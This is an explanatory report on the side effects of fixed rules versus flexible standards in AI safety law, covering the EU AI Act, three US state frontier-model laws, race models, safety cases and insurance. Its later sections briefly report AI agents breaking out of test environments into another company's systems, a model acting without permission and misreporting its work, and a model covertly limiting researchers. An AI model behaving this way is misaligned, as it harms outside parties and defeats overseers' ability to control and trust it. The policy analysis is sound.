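# Unintended side effects of rule-based safety regulation for AI systems

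## What fixed safety rules ask of AI developers

Rule-based AI safety law sets out in advance what developers and users of AI systems must do, such as run a particular test, report an accident within a set number of hours, or avoid a particular use. The European Union adopted a broad law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026 with narrower laws on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. Critics argue that fixed rules have unintended effects. They say that firms and users take less care once they have satisfied a rule, people stop using their own judgement, useful products never reach the market, and systems that meet identical requirements fail in identical ways at the same time. How far these criticisms hold depends first on what the rules require and which are already binding.

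### Fixed rules and flexible standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a fixed rule. The legislature sets it in advance, and a driver can check compliance by looking at the speedometer. But a driver doing 50 in thick fog obeys the limit and still endangers other people. "Drive with care" is a flexible standard. It states an aim, and a court decides afterwards what care required on that road in that weather. A driver who slows to 35 in the fog therefore cannot be certain that this was slow enough until a court rules.

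Road law therefore contains both, and so does AI law, often within a single article. Legislators disagree about how much of each to use. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended the act to follow California's approach. It also gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, so officials can specify more of the requirements later without a new statute.

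In this report, a "standard" is a general requirement such as "drive with care". But a "harmonised standard" in EU law is a detailed technical specification, which is much closer to a fixed rule such as a speed limit.

### What the four laws contain

The EU AI Act covers AI systems generally on the European market and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. The three state laws cover only developers of frontier models and follow a common template. California's SB 53 came first. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as very similar to the other two, with an outside audit as its most notable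 addition.

In a framework, a developer explains how it deals with catastrophic risk. In Illinois, this includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the required topics: risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluation, and the risks of using a model inside the company. New York's law requires the largest developers to publish their framework and follow it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The developer still decides what the framework says, and none of the three laws sets a numerical standard for how safe a model has to be.

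In the state laws, the "safety floor", the lowest level of safety that a rule allows, consists mostly of procedure and disclosure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and described it as much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Fixed rules in these laws take one of four forms. For each form, the table separates provisions that apply in December 2026 from those that have been enacted but do not yet apply. The European entries use the dates in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026.

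| Form of rule | Applies in December 2026 | Enacted, not yet applying |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | EU: more than 10²⁵ operations in training. California: $500 million in yearly revenue | New York and Illinois: $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Required procedure | EU: evaluation and adversarial testing of the largest models; prior authorisation for live face recognition by police | EU: human oversight of high-risk systems |
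| Audit or report | EU and California: incident reports | New York: incident reports. Illinois: incident reports and a yearly outside audit |
| Ban | EU: social scoring, untargeted scraping of face images and other practices; since 2 December 2026, sexual imagery of real people without their consent | None in these four laws |

Of the state laws, only California's is in force; New York's and most of Illinois's start in January 2027. Congress has not passed a comprehensive statute. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that lawmakers and industry were still disputing whether one national framework should replace the state laws. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers, though stricter state laws would stand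 under a summary that one of its sponsors released in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### How each form works

A threshold determines which developers a law covers. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) is classed as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions.

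The threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds it may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission may itself classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

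New York's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, as IRMI reports. A second test identifies large developers, who have the heaviest duties. New York's original text set that test at more than $100 million in computing spending. The final version replaced this with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and California's test for a large developer is $500 million in revenue, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes. Computing power and revenue measure what went into a model and the size of the firm, not danger, but a firm can look both up in its own records.

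A required procedure prescribes steps but not their outcome. The best-known example is human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and ensure that they serve their intended use, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as biometric identification and hiring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. People who complain that procedures dull human judgement usually point to this requirement, which does not apply before December 2027.

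A narrower human check is already binding. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the consolidated text of the rules for police who use live face recognition to identify people in public places. A court or an independent authority must first approve each use as necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police may start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The 24-hour limit is a fixed rule, but "necessary and proportionate" is a standard that takes judgment to apply.

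For developers, the procedure that matters today is model evaluation. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The law doesn't specify which tests to use. A provider may show compliance through a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate or by other adequate means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Once a harmonised standard exists, a provider who follows it will be presumed to conform. Most firms will probably follow its detailed specification, since any other route means persuading the Commission. In this way, a flexible duty can become something like a fixed rule without any change to the statute.

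Reporting duties differ in how precisely they set deadlines. The AI Act uses a standard, requiring providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Illinois will give developers 72 hours, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois also has an audit requirement that goes further than anything in California or New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, and that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. The audit checks whether the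 developer did what the law and its own framework require, but it need not establish that the model is safe.

Some of the European bans on AI are fixed rules. Nobody may market or use an AI system that builds face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage, and there is no exception for scraping done carefully. Other bans depend on judgement, such as the ban on manipulative techniques, which applies only where the distortion of someone's behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

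The two newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, cover sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. They mix the two kinds of law in one sentence. A developer breaks them if the system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. What counts as adequate will depend on the case. A deployer, the system's user, breaks them only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material.

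### Terms for the side effects

*Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every scratch may park more carelessly. In AI, the worry is that developers will take less care if they have a legal shield, such as the one California's bill SB 813 proposed for certified developers.

*Risk compensation* is taking more risks because one feels better protected, even when nobody else will cover the losses. For example, a cyclist might ride faster because she is wearing a helmet, or a patient might stop double-checking a chatbot's medical answers because he has heard that the government now regulates it.

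*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two safety filters each miss one dangerous request in a hundred. If their misses are independent, a dangerous request gets past both about once in ten thousand times. If both filters miss the same requests, one gets past both once in a hundred times, so the second filter adds nothing.

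The *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the rule, is easy to forget and hard to establish. CBS News reports that in September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes independent external audits. If one of these companies commissions an audit in 2028, when the Illinois duty begins, the law may have caused the audit, or the company might have commissioned it anyway.

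### Faults of fixed rules and faults of bad ones

People often blame a rule's side effects on its being fixed when the cause is something else. A speed limit near a school, for example, may fail to protect children because it is set too high, at 90, because it applies only to lorries when cars cause the accidents, or because the police don't enforce it. The council can correct all of these problems and still keep a fixed limit. But any single limit will be wrong on some days, such as when there is fog, and a limit of 50 alone gives a driver going 49 no reason to slow down.

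If a side effect would still occur under a flexible standard with the same ambition, targets and inspectors, the rule's fixed form did not cause it.

If a developer matched the capabilities of today's largest models using slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, its model would escape the presumption of systemic risk while being just as dangerous. This problem comes from fixing the threshold in advance, and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is meant to limit it.

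The EU's amended AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its new duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Developers could therefore have a reason to leave an old design alone even when a redesign would make it safer. This side effect, if it occurred, would come from the exemption rather than from fixed rules, because a duty of reasonable care with the same exemption would create the same incentive.

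It is harder to tell whether the flaws of revenue thresholds come from fixed rules in general or from the measure chosen. In Illinois, a firm with $400 million in revenue will owe no audit, even if its model is dangerous. A defender of fixed rules can say that the legislature should choose a better measure. Critics answer that a fixed rule needs something easy to count, which danger is not. The critics have a point, because the risk of poor targeting comes partly from using fixed rules at all, even if any particular threshold could be better.

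The European Union's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties suggest that the rules specified too little and that administration was slow. According to the amending regulation, the technical standards and guidance that would have told firms how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would have supervised them. Applying the duties on the original date in August 2026 would have risked a significant rise in costs. Firms faced binding duties whose details nobody had yet written down, which is close to what Governor Hochul disliked in the first RAISE Act.

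## The case against fixed rules

People who object to AI safety rules disagree about the alternative. Some want no new law, some want courts to deal with harm after it happens, and some want narrower fixed rules. They rely on three main arguments: officials know too little to write good rules in advance, restrictions leave the technology with a few companies, and existing law already covers the harms.

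### What the critics want instead

"We should do nothing about AI," concludes Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, according to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026). He complains that legislators are responding to predicted effects and ignoring measured ones. The article agrees with him but proposes only to wait, since it expects targeted laws once more data exist.

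In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm (2026) proposes starting with general law on fraud, negligence and defective products. He accepts a new rule if lawmakers name a specific danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the gap. James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, set a similar test in 2023. In *Rules for Robots*, he says regulators should first prove that a problem exists and is systemic, then define a measurable goal, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them.

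In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) calls for clear, enforceable rules against specific forms of misuse, which would be fixed rules. He criticizes a scheme in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private bodies verify whether AI systems meet them, which is closer to a flexible standard. He disagrees with regulators about what to regulate, but does not object to settling a rule's content in advance.

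Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of restrictive AI policy, oppose licences and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they ask governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. But they also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up most of California's SB 53 and much of what the American states have enacted.

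### Rules for the dangers officials already know

Bronwyn Howell argues from the history of the motor car in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post for the American Enterprise Institute. In the late nineteenth century, the law required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car. The car could go no faster than he walked, so it lost its main advantage over a horse. Howell thinks the officials had runaway carriages in mind, a familiar danger that grew with speed. But a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over a frightened horse.

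Howell argues that when people face something they don't understand, they substitute a familiar problem and apply its existing remedy. She suspects that AI regulators are doing this with risk-management tools that assume known consequences and measurable risks. These tools may delay AI's benefits while leaving the real danger unaddressed. They may also make the public less careful. People who trusted the man with the flag had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars, a skill they needed once the law changed.

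Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A law that classes all of hiring or insurance as "high-risk" puts software that decides who gets hired in the same category as software that turns a scanned form into text. Risk varies more between tasks than between industries, and new tasks will appear that legislators haven't thought of.

The flag story is weaker support than it first appears. The British Parliament wrote the flag rule in 1865 for heavy steam traction engines, and light cars fell under it when they arrived two decades later. In 1896, Parliament freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions, and in 1903 it introduced registration and driving licences and raised the speed limit. These were all fixed rules, including the three-ton threshold, so the story shows a legislature replacing one bad rule that had outlived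 its purpose with better fixed rules. Critics can fairly answer that the correction came about a decade after light cars arrived, which is a very long time in AI. Howell gives no accident figures to support her claim about careless pedestrians, so that part of her argument is conjecture.

An official who can't foresee the dangers of a new model also can't know that leaving it unregulated is safe. Some fixed rules are useful precisely when nobody knows what will go wrong. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, for example, doesn't require anyone to predict them, although somebody must still define "serious" in advance.

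Now that there are incidents to study, the argument for waiting for evidence no longer settles the dispute over fixed rules, which has become a dispute about what the evidence calls for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that this was a fairly strong case of loss of control. He attributes similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta to testers who had left models connected to the internet by mistake. He concludes from all of these incidents that companies should build better test environments, and that a pause in development would let attackers catch up with defenders. Someone else could read the same incidents as grounds for a mandatory containment test.

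### Restrictions and concentration

Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026 that the "AI safety" movement makes AI less safe. In his view, would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, are pushing to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses.

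Stout gives an institutional version of this argument. Licensed verifiers would need access to a company's private systems, authority to demand information and power to withdraw certificates. The companies they assess would pay them, as in the credit-rating business, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Stout also expects such a system to slow the spread of defensive AI. He thinks security depends on many separate firms, and eventually individuals, having tools that detect and respond to attacks. His point about payment also applies to the yearly audit in Illinois, where the developer hires its own auditor, although that law offers no certificate.

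If rules allow only a few companies to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread through Microsoft Windows. They add that only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. The restriction could also collapse suddenly if, for example, someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, leaving society with few other defences.

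*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders can see inside their own systems. The paper doesn't claim that this was painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of internet worms. It also concedes that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But it says open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so it doesn't expect restrictions to give defenders more time than that.

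Much therefore depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The record with software flaws supports the critics, but it may not carry over to biology, because people can't be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be patched. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor propose guarding the later steps of an attack, such as orders for synthetic DNA.

Some of the suspicion is about companies' motives for supporting regulation. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September 2026 that AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions might be "moat digging", or shutting out smaller rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe also sees a conflict of interest, but he says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest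 problem* (2026) that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held". A company's motive is a reason to read its proposals closely, but it isn't evidence of whether a rule would work.

The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* (2026) reports that researchers discovered Anthropic's model Fable 5 was covertly limiting their work, and that the company responded by making the limits visible. According to the article, security researchers must now run their tests on open models, which supports the claim that restricted access can hamper defenders. But Anthropic chose the limits itself, so the case is poor evidence about regulation.

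The main reply to these arguments is that only some kinds of regulation concentrate power. Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argues that regulation is needed to keep power from concentrating in trillion-dollar AI companies. This is compatible with Petti's argument if they have different rules in mind, since a costly licence keeps small firms out but a duty on the largest firms to disclose their risks doesn't. None of the three state laws requires a licence to build or release a model. The FRONTIER Act would introduce licensing, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the full scheme applies only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. He also reports the critics' answer that a regulator could move the thresholds later.

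Open models may not end concentration either. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues from the left that wider use of open-weight models could leave ownership of the most powerful systems and the computing infrastructure unchanged. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories of a July 2026 letter in favour of such models.

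### Whether existing law is enough

Chisholm points out that general law has no exemption for AI, so fraud is still fraud if a chatbot commits it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Civil-rights statutes cover hiring by algorithm, and antitrust law forbids price-fixing by software as well as by people. Chisholm thinks liability already gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm, and that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a legislature trying to imagine them.

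This mostly supports flexible standards, since negligence law requires reasonable care. But Air Canada is an easy example, with an identifiable company, a definite error and a modest loss. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to precautionary rules for AI, but they note that the cause of a harm is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits can discourage new technology. The objection that fixed rules suppress innovation can therefore apply to liability too.

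Existing law can also stop working without anyone breaking it. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives an example in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026). The US government generally needs a warrant to wiretap a citizen, but it may buy and analyse commercial data about her. That used to matter little, because paying an analyst to follow one ordinary family was too expensive. AI agents bring the cost close to zero, so the protection has largely gone even though the statute hasn't changed. Ball is wary of broad regulation, so his example carries some weight.

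Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, consider what happens when a legislature leaves old law in place. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. A government without an AI statute may still act, with little public explanation, under powers that Congress granted for other purposes. The realistic alternative to a fixed rule may be an official's decision, which is less predictable than a rule or a court.

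### Rules that fail and rules that do harm

A rule can fail to help without making anything worse. If the man with the flag prevented no accidents, the rule failed, but that failure wasted only his wages. The rule also did harm by holding every car to walking pace. Howell makes both kinds of claim about AI law. Stout argues that checking whole systems is an inefficient way to stop misuse, which would be a failure, and that verifiers would also do harm by slowing down defensive AI. If Chisholm is right that existing law suffices, new rules fail in the sense that they are redundant. He also argues that they do harm, because compliance costs that large firms could survive put startups out of business.

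Showing that a rule missed its target doesn't show that anyone would be safer without it. Claims of harm also depend on how restrictive the rule is. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) warned of lost medical breakthroughs in response to a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Requiring developers to report accidents would not cause that loss.

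The US Federal Aviation Administration's drone rules have been cited both for and against fixed rules. Chisholm cites the requirement that drones stay within sight of their operators unless the agency grants a waiver, which holds back deliveries of medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the agency's 2016 rules, which they say ended legal uncertainty and led to rapid growth in registered drones and certified pilots. Both accounts can be true, since one rule clarified what people were allowed to do and the other forbids something useful.

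### Four predictions

The critics' claims about side effects can be tested if they are stated as predictions. Each prediction below compares a fixed rule with a flexible standard that has the same ambition and enforcement, so that only the form differs.

1. **Less care.** Once a fixed rule applies, firms that used to do more than it requires will cut their safety work towards the minimum, and users will check AI systems less. One formal model shows how a weak rule could reduce safety. The prediction is false if firms keep up their extra work and users check as much as before.

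2. **Weaker judgement.** People who must follow a set procedure to oversee an AI system will catch fewer of its errors than equally skilled people who are told only to prevent harm. It is false if they catch as many or more.

3. **Lost innovation.** Fewer useful AI products will reach the market, or they will arrive later. A fall in the total number of products wouldn't be enough to show this, because the missing ones might have been useless or dangerous, a difficulty that also affects studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The prediction is false if useful products arrive in the same numbers and at the same time.

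4. **Failure together.** Systems that comply with the same fixed rule will fail on the same inputs, or at the same time, more often than systems whose developers chose their own safeguards. It is false if their failures overlap no more than those of the other systems.

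## The case for fixed rules and the case for flexible ones

Most of the critics would wait for more evidence or let the courts deal with harm. Many other people want binding law now but disagree about its form. Defenders of fixed rules want the legislature to settle in advance what developers must do. Supporters of flexible regulation also want binding duties for developers, but would let those duties change as AI models change.

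### What a fixed rule is good for

Under the Illinois law, an official can check whether a developer reported an accident on time by comparing two dates. Under the EU's duty to report "without undue delay", the official has to argue about how much delay was justified, against a company that knows far more about what happened that week. Defenders of fixed rules accept that a 72-hour deadline will sometimes be slightly too long or too short, but they prefer it to a sound principle that the state can't enforce.

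Firms also gain from knowing what the law requires. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. A developer that owes only "reasonable care" may wait years for a court to decide what that means. This is a fair reply to Chisholm, who would rely on judges. But the argument supports only clear rules, and the EU's postponed high-risk duties were not clear.

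Some of the demand for rules comes from the industry. In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national requirements for the most advanced systems, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). One reason a company might want such rules, according to an opinion piece in The National, is that no firm has to show restraint alone if every firm must be careful.

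### The race between developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) turns that idea into a formal model in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

Each firm divides its limited resources, such as engineers and computing power, between speed and safety. Moving engineers from speed to safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it slows the firm down and so lowers its chance of reaching AGI first.

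As the number of firms developing AGI grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Moving engineers to safety only delays a firm that has no rivals, but if it has nine, it may lose the chance to build AGI first, and any of the nine could still cause a catastrophe however careful it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that an industry has 1,000 engineers. Two firms might put 600 of them on speed, while ten smaller firms might put 800 on it. With ten firms, AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to be disastrous.

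When more than a critical number of firms compete to build AGI, its expected value is negative even for them, yet they keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. That could explain why some company heads warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology.

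According to the paper that presents the model, a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer work gives its rivals less reason to hurry, and all the firms can end up better off. A law can make such a commitment believable when a promise would not be, and it may do the same between a developer and the firms that build on its AI model.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes a catastrophe on AGI's arrival less likely, because the firms can do more safety work. A fixed cap on computing power is easy to write and check, but in a race between two or three firms, it could make AGI more dangerous even while delaying it.

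All of this assumes that coming first is enormously valuable, that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, and that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Under different assumptions, the pressure on firms changes. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves, so a reckless firm has its own reason to slow down.

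Speed and safety don't always compete. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it tended to go ahead with tasks without permission and was not always honest about what it had done. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the cancellation as an ordinary decision about a model that would not have been good for users. When customers want the safer product, a firm needs less legal pressure to provide it.

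Some evidence comes from experiments with people as well as from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the players were not running companies and could not be sued over their choices.

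*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares rules in a related model. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power that each lab gives to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If the law instead made every lab use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the starting level, the probability would fall only to about 54%.

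These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that labs race at the speed he had assumed. The comparison between the two rules is more useful than either number. In this model, a limit on speed helps far more than a duty to work harder on safety. None of the three state laws limits speed, and Gan points out that the White House accord doesn't either. If the race is the main danger, the states' fixed rules do little about it.

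The race argument also supports any duty that binds all firms, whether fixed or flexible. A fixed rule probably has an advantage, because a lab will slow down only if it believes its rivals have done so. It can more easily check whether they comply with a published limit than whether they are taking "reasonable care".

### Whether a lead lasts

A national law binds only the firms under its jurisdiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that regulation can sometimes stop competitors within a country from abandoning safety, but that this is much harder between countries. Opponents of regulation therefore say that a country with strict rules will lose to one without them, usually meaning that the United States will lose to China.

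Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says it makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

He thinks the first condition fails because AI, like other software, spreads. He cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A government that repeals a safety rule therefore gives up lasting protection for an advantage of only months.

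On the second condition, Abiri relies largely on environmental law, where a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then to give more people access to help with biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with systems they can't control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too.

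This argument is weakest in assuming that a lead of a few months matters little. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking, and this is the case that people who want to race have in mind. A narrowing gap on 2025 benchmarks can't rule it out. Fast diffusion also poses a problem for defenders of rules, because some critics cite it as a reason not to restrict access. Both arguments may be right. If capabilities spread within months, a country gains little time by either dropping its rules or restricting access.

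Abiri makes a better case for regulation than for fixed rules, because a country could accept all his arguments and still prefer duties that adapt.

### Safety cases

One way to write such a duty is to require the developer to produce a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Firms in aviation and nuclear power already write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines a safety case by the context in which a system will run, so a case for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model once it can operate a computer.

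Suppose a developer wants to train an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and claims that it won't attack anyone else's computers. The developer might argue that the agent can't reach the internet and that, if it did, staff would stop it in time. The developer could support the first point with a record of failed attempts to escape, and the second with a drill that timed how fast staff responded to an alarm. A reviewer then looks for the weakest point in the argument, such as a forgotten connection to another service.

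If the law requires only a convincing safety case, developers can change their safeguards without a new statute. Suppose that in June 2026 a legislature had required only that developers test agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Developers could add that lesson to their safety cases immediately, while the legislature would have to amend its rule. But developers writing a safety case in June might have relied on the sandbox too.

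OpenAI proposed its own version on 29 September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the developer would write a safety case before a run starts. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

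The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring. They also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do. One recommendation is a fixed rule that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI also admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

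A safety case is hard to enforce because the developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and knows the system best. In OpenAI's version, the company's managers also judge the result, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz, who praised the proposal, would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

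If the law required safety cases, public officials would need the expertise to judge them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* puts the team that enforces the EU AI Act at 36 people. An official can confirm a missed deadline by checking a calendar, but to reject a safety case, they must find the flaw in a long technical argument and defend that finding against the firm that wrote the case.

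In the scenario Gan's paper uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%. The 40% is a judgement that the AI Futures Project supplied and Gan put into his model. Nobody has measured such an effect, so the figure is not evidence on this point.

A flexible duty may also need a fixed threshold to trigger it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They favour measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs' scores are hard to compare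 and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. OpenAI would thus have the same trouble finding a good measure as the legislatures that chose computing power and revenue.

### Compulsory insurance

A chemical company worth $1 billion can cause $10 billion of damage but lose only what it owns. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because no court can make it pay the rest. If the law makes the company insure for the full $10 billion, an insurer will owe money when a tank leaks, so it has a reason to inspect the tanks and charge more if they are rusty.

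Insurance also creates moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, but he says the company did not fund the research.

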